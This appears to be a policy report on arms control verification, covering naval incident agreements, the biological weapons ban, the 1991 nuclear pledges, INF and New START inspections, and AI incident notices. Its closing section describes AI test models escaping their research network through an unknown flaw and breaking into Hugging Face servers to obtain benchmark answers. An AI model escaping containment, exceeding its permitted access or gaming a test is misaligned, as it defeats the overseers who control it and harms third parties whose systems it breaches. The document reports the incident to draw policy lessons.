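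The agreement did not need inspectors. A crew targeted by a violation saw it happen and could photograph it, and its navy could respond in kind the next day. At an annual review meeting, officers from the two navies went through the past year's incidents in private, with photographs and film as evidence. The meetings let each side complain without turning every near miss into a diplomatic quarrel. This was a sort of verification, but it relied on each side seeing the other's conduct during normal operations, which would be much harder to arrange for a promise about what happens inside a building.

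Often-cited figures from American naval officials put serious incidents at more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s and about forty in 1982–83. Incidents probably did fall, since both navies wanted to keep the agreement. The size of the fall is less certain, because the figures come from one side and depend on what its officers counted as serious. Relations between the two countries also improved for much of the 1970s, which may explain part of the fall.

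The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine surfaced under the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* and struck it. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed. Such rules help captains who want to avoid a collision, but they do little to stop a government that intends one. The problem remains, and SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, expected armed forces to operate near each other more often, particularly at sea.

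### Renouncing biological weapons alone

In May 1969 the Nixon administration began a review of its policy on chemical and biological weapons, and on 25 November Nixon signed the resulting decision. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the main documents. Nixon announced that the United States would give up both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, without requiring any Soviet promise in return. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* recounts that the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years while continuing research on defences.

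The stronger case for Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme is that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so its own germs added little. As a rich country with a large nuclear arsenal, it also had more to lose than most if other countries learned that a cheap weapon of mass destruction worked. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whose archive holds the documents, pressed this argument on officials at the time. The official explanation was partly that biological weapons were unpredictable, which is less convincing because the programme had finally begun to succeed after 25 years of work.

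If that reasoning is correct, the American renunciation did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Moscow tested this severely by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanding its own programme, which was close to total cheating. The United States was in more danger than it knew, but it is hard to see how an American germ stockpile would have made it safer. Intelligence and better defences might have, and Nixon's decision allowed both.

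The same choice would have looked different to a government without nuclear weapons, because biological weapons might have been its only affordable deterrent and giving them up unilaterally could have been a serious loss. The classification therefore depends on what other weapons a country has.

The decision did little to reassure Moscow. Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* examines both its causes and its unintended consequences. Soviet scientists who later left the secret programme said that they and their colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. Nixon gave Moscow no reliable way to check. A government can benefit from a step that its rival doesn't believe in, but it should not count on the rival following.

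### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would destroy all of its nuclear artillery shells (roughly 1,300) and warheads for short-range ballistic missiles (roughly 850). It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush said he would do this however Moscow reacted, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps.

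Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, notes that the package required reciprocity only for a proposed dialogue and a proposed formal treaty, which became START II. American officials had told the Soviet Union and close allies about the package only a few hours before the announcement, and only at the highest level. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with pledges of his own. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), which summarises declassified transcripts of calls between Bush and Gorbachev, quotes experts who consider it the "most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the arms race. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the pledges for Russia in January 1992. The exchange took about four months, while the treaty on long-range weapons signed in July 1991 had taken nine years.

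These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no inspections, data exchange or agreed definitions. They covered far more Soviet weapons than American ones. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) calculated that the Soviet Union would destroy almost 75 percent of its tactical warheads if it carried out Gorbachev's promises. On those figures, about 3,000 to 5,500 would have been left. The agency's doubts were at least partly about whether Gorbachev could carry out the pledges, a problem inspections would not have solved, and it expected him to ask for American help.

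#### What each side gained

Several American officials wanted to get rid of some of these weapons anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes a study by the military's Joint Staff that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and prone to trouble, and because accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the idea. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. The failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 then persuaded Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat.

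The artillery shells were nearly useless, so the United States probably benefited from giving them up on its own. If Gorbachev had done nothing in return, it would have lost little, although it would have missed the larger benefit of getting Soviet warheads out of a collapsing country's front-line units. The United States was more careful with weapons it might still need, and kept those cuts reversible. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping a significant portion of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. It also kept nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe.

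Sokov and Potter find that the Soviet motives for responding closely resembled the American ones. A government that feared losing control of its warheads would gain by gathering them up whatever Washington did. In the autumn of 1991, the initiatives were therefore close to unconditional for both sides, or at least most of the measures in them were.

#### Whether Russia kept its word

Both countries made large cuts, but nobody outside Russia can say exactly what it did. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia now has about 1,794 tactical warheads. Set beside the pledges, their figures look like this:

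| Type of weapon | What Gorbachev and Yeltsin pledged | Estimated Russian warheads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, artillery and mines | Eliminate all | About 232, for short- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles |
| Naval weapons | Take all off ships and attack submarines; eliminate a third | About 767 |
| Air and missile defence | Withdraw to central bases; eliminate half | About 307, including coastal defence |
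| Air-launched weapons | Eliminate half | About 488 |

The naval figure does not show that Russia broke its promise, because Gorbachev and Yeltsin's pledges let it keep part of its naval stockpile ashore. Kristensen and colleagues see no sign that Russia normally puts warheads on its tactical launchers. No one can judge whether Russia kept the pledges to eliminate a third or a half, because Moscow never published its starting number.

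The land-based missiles are the clearest problem. In October 1991 a Soviet deputy foreign minister told American officials that, once Moscow had carried out the pledges, it would have no nuclear warheads left for surface-to-surface missiles below intercontinental range. Yeltsin also promised to stop making such warheads. If Russia has 232 of them today, it has not kept its pledges on these missiles, and it can't easily argue that the pledges don't cover new warheads.

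The American government has not been consistent about whether Russia complied with the initiatives. In 2004 a senior State Department official said publicly that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that these were goodwill gestures, not obligations. Arms Control and International Security Papers' *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department review covering 1984 to 2020, described a worsening Russian record across a range of agreements. Yet Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that the department's 2022 compliance report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. A year later the State Department (2023) moved the subject to an appended report to the Senate and said it was discussing it there voluntarily.

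Part of the confusion arises because most Russian launchers for these weapons can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so counting launchers does not give the number of warheads. American intelligence agencies have watched this arsenal for decades, yet for several years they have put the total only between 1,000 and 2,000. Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen and his co-authors work, can rise without anyone having seen a new weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a Federation estimate of 1,477 warheads. The Federation's latest figure is 317 higher, largely because the researchers revised their numbers to fit a total that the American military published in March 2026.

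The evidence rules out the worst outcome, a large-scale increase in Russia's nuclear stockpile. In 2020 the American military command responsible for nuclear weapons predicted significant growth, driven mainly by tactical weapons, but by March 2026 the State Department had seen no sign of a large-scale increase.

#### A step that changed type

After 1991, Russia's conventional forces decayed while NATO's stayed strong, and Russia came to value tactical nuclear weapons as a way to make up the difference. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia's nuclear stockpile would be about 40 percent smaller without them. The promise to eliminate land-based warheads had suited Moscow in 1991, but Russia later stood to gain by breaking it, so for Russia it became a conditional limit with nothing to enforce it. Giving up the artillery shells probably still served American interests. The initiatives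 were therefore mostly unconditional when the two sides made them, but what remained of them later depended partly on trust.

Acting first had the disadvantage of weakening Washington's bargaining position. It had few tactical weapons left to trade for a verified treaty, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Russia has rejected American efforts to negotiate limits on these weapons. Comparing unilateral action only with inaction misses this disadvantage. But the Soviet Union ceased to exist three months after Bush's speech. If he had waited for a treaty with inspections, Soviet warheads would probably have stayed scattered among more units and republics during the negotiations, when Moscow's control over them was weakest.

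## Why nuclear limits could be checked and the biological weapons ban could not

The 1991 pledges came without inspections, although American and Soviet officers had by then spent three years counting missiles at each other's bases under a separate treaty. During those years, Soviet scientists kept developing germ weapons that their government had promised in 1972 to give up, and no foreign inspector had a right to look for them. The nuclear pledges held better largely because of what each agreement limited and how much of it another country could see. Soviet honesty can't explain the difference, because the same government made both promises.

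### How good the checks have to be

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party is keeping an agreement. In the arms talks of the 1970s, American officials settled on a standard they called adequate verification. They accepted that they might miss some violations, but they wanted the chance of detection to be high enough to deter cheating and wanted to find any violation that mattered early enough to respond before it did serious harm.

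A short calculation gives a rough idea of how high the chance must be. Suppose a government that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the other side catches it, both measured against what it would get by keeping its word. If the chance of being caught is p, its expected return from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating stops paying when that falls below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L)

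With G at 5 and L at 15, the other side needs a more than 25 percent chance of detecting cheating. In the earlier example of testing AI models before release, with a competitive loss of 3, a government gained 1 by cheating and would have lost 4 if the agreement collapsed, so a 20 percent chance would be enough. Several weak checks can together reach these levels. Three independent inspections, each with a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, have a combined chance of 27 percent.

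The formula makes the inspecting side's job look easier than it is. It assumes that nobody accuses an honest government, that a cheat who is caught keeps nothing, and that a penalty always follows. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time, with G still at 5 and L at 15, raises the bar:

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| An honest government has a 10 percent chance of suffering the penalty anyway | 32.5% |
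| A cheat who is caught pays the penalty but keeps the whole gain | 33% |
| The victim responds to only one in three violations it finds, and the cheat otherwise keeps the gain | 75% |

False alarms also make it harder to tell whether an alarm reflects real cheating. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring catches half of all violations but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of honest years, only about one alarm in five is real. A government that retaliates after every alarm will usually be punishing a rival that complied. American intelligence faced a similar problem in 1973, when it spotted new Soviet silos that might have held missiles forbidden by an agreement signed the year before. Soviet officials explained that the silos were launch-control posts, and the United States kept watching and eventually agreed. If it had abandoned the agreement when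 it first saw the silos, it would have been responding to a violation that had not happened.

The figure for late detection is probably too favorable, because a country that has already gained a decisive advantage by cheating may be impossible to punish. The danger is breakout, which means breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Monitoring that takes six months to detect a violation is adequate if the violation takes five years to matter, but useless if it takes five weeks.

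The need for a response is the easiest part to neglect. Even perfect detection would not deter if the victim acted on fewer than a quarter of the violations it found, as the last row of the table shows. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. One case offers some support. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty, a charge Russia still denied according to The Moscow Times (2024). The United States did not leave the treaty until 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile.

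### What each side could see from outside

In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela to find out how well the United States could detect nuclear tests from a distance. One branch paid for seismology to detect underground explosions. Another built satellites to watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere, and a third developed ground-based detectors.

The scope of the 1963 test-ban treaty closely matched what such instruments could detect. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor for itself, but still allowed underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It lowered its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and the two sides gave up on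 a complete ban. The first Vela satellites went into orbit a week after the treaty took effect.

Even good instruments can produce disputed evidence. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the far South Atlantic, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel decided it was probably something else, perhaps a tiny meteoroid striking the satellite. Many intelligence analysts thought it was a nuclear test, most likely an Israeli one, and the dispute remains unresolved.

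The same approach produced the first limits on long-range missiles. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the two governments froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles. They checked compliance through national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Each promised not to interfere with the other's tools or deliberately hide things in ways that would defeat them. The promise gave satellites a kind of legal protection and made a large new effort at concealment a violation the other side could see.

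Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare SALT I with a similar freeze proposed in 1964, which failed. They attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough by 1972 to make inspectors unnecessary. They find the same pattern between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships but never tanks or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and a French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. An aircraft factory, by contrast, could switch from making airliners to making bombers.

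Choosing limits that are easy to check can leave important weapons unlimited. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries added more of them to their missiles during the 1970s.

#### Measuring explosions at each other's test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each could record the other's tests from abroad, but estimating a test's yield from seismic waves requires knowing the local rock. The hard rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought it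 had overestimated the Soviet yields by not fully accounting for this difference.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, an American team measured the yield of a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and a Soviet team measured that of an American one in Nevada. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield. The experiment also gave both countries explosions of known size against which to calibrate their distant seismographs. In 1990 they agreed on detailed monitoring rules, and the treaty came into force, sixteen years after it was signed.

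### What inspectors might learn

Few governments let inspectors in, even though doing so could prove their compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors can learn more than whether a government is complying. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles might also reveal how to attack the base. Under what they call the transparency–security trade-off, monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring side may gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the agreement.

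In their model, one country decides whether to arm, and the other decides whether to offer it a deal or respond with war or an arms race. The temptation to cheat sets a minimum level of openness, much like the 25 percent above, and the military value of the secrets that inspections would expose sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections exposed no secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response. With complete openness, a country would gain exactly as much by cheating as by arming openly without a deal, and both countries would save the cost of an arms race by agreeing. Fear of cheating therefore can't fully explain why arms control fails, and something must also stop governments from allowing more inspection.

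Iraq is a clear case of how weapons inspections could also threaten a government's survival. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places more than any others, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that did not exist by 2003.

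The paper also claims that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection. That seems too strong, because by the paper's own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and it hid much from inspectors in the early 1990s. Domestic politics probably also matters more than the paper's model allows. Vaynman's later book, which New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises, argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership changes can make rivals more willing to sign. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 seems to fit this pattern.

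### Counting missiles without studying them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of these missiles sat on vehicles that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, including stealth technology, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either.

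The final rules were narrower. Each side listed its missiles and sites, and inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could return at short notice. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the host had to get a team of at most ten inspectors to a site within nine hours, and the team then had 24 hours there. Each country could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. Counting every type of visit, the United States had made more than 400 inspections by May 1991 and the Soviet Union more than 230, according to FAS. By then the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

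Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's plants that had once made or assembled the banned missiles. According to FAS, up to 30 inspectors lived at each site, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles coming out. They did not need to see the production line. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that Votkinsk mattered because it had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looked much like it.

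#### Telling one warhead from three

The SS-25 caused a second problem at the bases. It travelled in a sealed canister on a truck, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. Opening every canister would have exposed a modern missile that the treaty did not cover. But warheads give off neutrons, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one, so neutron measurements could distinguish the two missiles without opening the canisters.

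The two sides turned this difference into a test:

1. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and measured the neutrons coming from missiles that both sides agreed were genuine. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At later inspections, the team measured only the outside of each canister while the hosts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
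3. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it was not, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the team could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

A neutron count was attractive because it is a crude measurement. The pattern along the canister can distinguish one warhead from three but reveals little about how a warhead works. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that no other INF check involved the nuclear parts of the weapons. Opening canisters at random also guarded against faked readings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the detector as an example of the objective physical measurement that AI so far lacks.

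#### From missiles to warheads

START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range missiles and bombers that the INF Treaty had not covered. If a host declared that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could now use the neutron detectors to check that it gave off no neutrons, as Sandia Lab News describes. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, a country had to give the host a specimen of each detector to examine before first using one, presumably so that the host could make sure it recorded nothing besides neutrons.

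New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. Counting warheads meant looking inside the missiles, so the treaty relied on sampling. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts covered its warheads to hide their shape, opened its nose, and let the inspectors count the covered objects.

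Each side could make ten such visits a year, plus eight to check weapons that were not deployed. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, inspectors would have had a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded one by checking a single missile at random, and a 65 percent chance by checking ten. This assumes that the hosts could not swap missiles after hearing the choice, which the treaty tried to prevent by freezing movement at the base. Still, 65 percent is far above the 25 percent in the example, and inspectors would have needed to check only a small fraction of the force to reach it.

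### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no legally binding limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has replaced it. The checks had stopped years earlier. The two countries suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

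The last three years of the treaty therefore tested how much satellites and other outside methods could detect on their own. These methods did fairly well. FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department, relying on national technical means, judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The American government could rule out a large excess but was unsure whether there had been a small one.

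Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally answered. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The United States says it wants a better treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. New START's promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed with the treaty.

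On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no negotiations were under way.

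The remaining limit is conditional. Russia says it is keeping it, the United States has not promised to, and each watches the other from outside. The stability of this arrangement depends partly on how quickly either country could exceed the limit. FAS estimates that the United States could load bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers within days or weeks, and could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Both arsenals could nearly double. But each country already has well over a thousand deployed warheads and can retaliate with a fraction of them, so a rival that noticed a build-up after a few months would still have time to respond.

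### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes, or weapons designed to spread them. The ban depends on purpose and does not forbid any particular microbe, fermenter or laboratory, because a country needs dangerous microbes to make vaccines against them.

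The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The negotiators knew these measures were weak. But Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his government did not think inspections could reliably find anyone else's.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its height. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one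 plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a single wartime production run. Because the plant could produce weapons within weeks, it did not need a peacetime stockpile, and outsiders would have had little to count.

Western governments had clues that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the laboratory and raised the matter under the convention, but could not prove its suspicion, and some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

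In the same few years that American officials failed to settle a real violation, they also publicised an accusation that was probably false. In 1981 the United States charged the Soviet Union and its allies with using toxins in Southeast Asia, citing yellow spots on leaves. Meselson and others later identified the spots they examined as bee droppings.

A defector and foreign visitors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American visitors toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but what they saw, including chambers for testing how explosives disperse germs, led them to conclude that the work was offensive. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed that September to wider visits, but the arrangement broke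 down within a few years over access to Russian military laboratories, which no foreign inspector has seen since.

The visits of 1991 suggest that inspectors could have checked the ban to some extent, because a programme employing 60,000 people was hard to disguise from experts standing in the building. Inspectors with a right to visit suspicious sites might well have had more than a 25 percent chance of exposing a programme that size, but a much poorer chance of exposing a small one. In Iraq, inspectors had powers no treaty has ever granted, yet Coe and Vaynman note that most of the biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspectors had begun to corner Iraq shortly before the defection by tracing imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, but getting that far had taken them four years.

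#### The protocol talks

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for verifying compliance. The draft would have required countries to declare their vaccine plants, high-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes. An international body would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001, when the text of about 200 pages was nearly complete, the Bush administration rejected it. American officials said the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and US biological defence programmes.

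These two complaints match the two ends of Coe and Vaynman's range. The draft protocol was too weak to reassure Washington about other countries and too intrusive for Washington to accept at home. European allies thought it would still have helped by making cheating riskier and more expensive. Some evidence supported the American complaint about effectiveness. In 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon project in Nevada used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small plant that could have produced anthrax, to see how easily someone could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless bacteria. The defence programme that ran such projects was among the things the United States did not want foreign inspectors to examine.

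### Chemical weapons, a middle case

Unlike the biological weapons ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, which the United States completed in 2023, and they visit civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. A factory may cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection, which partly protects trade secrets.

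Chemical agents are easier to monitor than biological ones because armies need tonnes of them, usually in bunkers or shells that inspectors can count. Monitoring is also easier because chemical agents do not multiply, whereas a vial of bacteria can seed a large batch in days.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have done better with declared stocks than with hidden ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents, but it went on using chemical weapons. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 came from a class Russia had never declared. Members may demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but none has done so. Perhaps they fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the other country would demand one in return.

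### The properties that decided the outcome

| Property | Long-range missiles | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Silos, submarine tubes, missiles | Tonnes of agent, filled shells | Few, since microbes multiply |
| Visible facilities | Mostly, from space | Large stockpiles yes, small plants often not | Little to distinguish them from outside |
| Separable civilian use | Almost complete | Partial | Poor |
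| Slow breakout | Months or years for most large increases | Weeks to months | Days to weeks with a plant ready |
| Tolerable intrusion | After narrow rules and crude sensors | Mostly, with equipment covered | Never agreed |

Missile submarines have no civilian use, so a satellite image of one is clear evidence of a military capability. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that dual-use technology is hardest to control when outsiders can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and when it is woven into both the armed forces and the economy. When both are true, inspections must be more intrusive to reveal anything useful, and each further step exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Biology already had much of this problem in 1972, and the growth of the drug industry made it worse.

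Governments could change some of these properties by design. Before the neutron test, it seemed that inspectors would have to open a missile's canister to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. Before the Joint Verification Experiment, the geology of a test site could make a permitted nuclear test look like a violation. In both cases engineers found a way to measure what inspectors needed to know while revealing little else. No one has found an equivalent for germs, where compliance often depends on what a scientist intends to do with them.

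Nuclear limits and the biological weapons ban also differ in how large a violation must be to matter. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons make less difference above a hundred than above zero. New START's high ceilings made a small violation nearly pointless. The biological weapons ban set the limit at zero, and a country could make the weapons secretly and in quantity, so even a modest programme might have mattered.

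### Was the biological ban worthless?

The convention almost completely failed to restrain Moscow. Iraq signed it in 1972 but had not ratified it when it built germ weapons in the 1980s. South Africa was a full member when it started its own secret programme. Judged only as a conditional limit, the convention performed about as the deterrence condition would predict, which is that governments that want the weapons will cheat when they are unlikely to be detected or punished.

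Britain had ended its offensive biological weapons work in the 1950s and the United States in 1969, so both gave up almost nothing by signing the ban. The treaty, which nearly 190 countries have now joined, gave them a basis for criminal laws at home and for pressing Yeltsin in 1992. These benefits were small compared with those of a working ban, but they did not depend on Soviet honesty.

Governments could have signed the treaty and kept looking for violations, but a sceptic could argue that signing an unverified promise did harm by encouraging false confidence. Western intelligence agencies did underestimate the Soviet programme for years, and without the treaty governments might have spent more on vaccines and detectors. Some Soviet officials may also have seen an opening in a field their rivals had left, but this is a weaker charge against the treaty because Nixon's decision had already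 created that opening.

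## AI measures that pay off whatever the other side does

Several proposals for reducing AI risk would do a country little harm even if its rival cheated, as was true of the biological weapons ban for Britain and the United States. A country that warns its rival about its own AI accidents, fixes its software, guards its models or tests them would usually gain something even if the rival did none of these things. But the gain depends on the details, and getting them wrong could make a safe measure risky.

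### The Hugging Face incident

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the company's research network and into the servers of Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account (2026), its staff had turned off safeguards that normally make the models refuse, in order to find out how well they could hack. The models were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which Tom's Hardware describes as roughly 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They could not reach the internet directly, but they could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to get them.

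Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents that left more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company could not tell which model powered the agents. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the ones involved on 21 July, ten days after the break-in.

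Hugging Face is based in New York, and the ten days caused no diplomatic trouble. If the models had guessed that a Chinese university held the answers, Chinese investigators would have found a large, unexplained automated attack coming from the United States. A milder incident may already have affected an American ally. EconoTimes, a weak source, reports that OpenAI disclosed a June 2026 case in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service.

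### What a notice could contain

OpenAI could have cleared up the most dangerous uncertainty in a few lines. A first notice to a foreign government after such an accident might include:

- whose system it was, and that nobody had ordered the intrusion
- when it began, and whether it had stopped
- network addresses and other traces, so that the recipient could look for it on its own systems
- what the sender did not yet know, and when it would write again
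- a technical contact

The promise to follow up matters because early accounts are incomplete. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but would not give a date. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other online services.

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a voluntary channel for technical facts in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* and want to keep attribution out of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by a colleague in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), wants a hotline partly to clarify attribution. The two positions are closer than they look. A channel would probably not survive if the two sides used it to accuse each other, but the most useful fact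 a notice can contain is that the incident was the sender's own.

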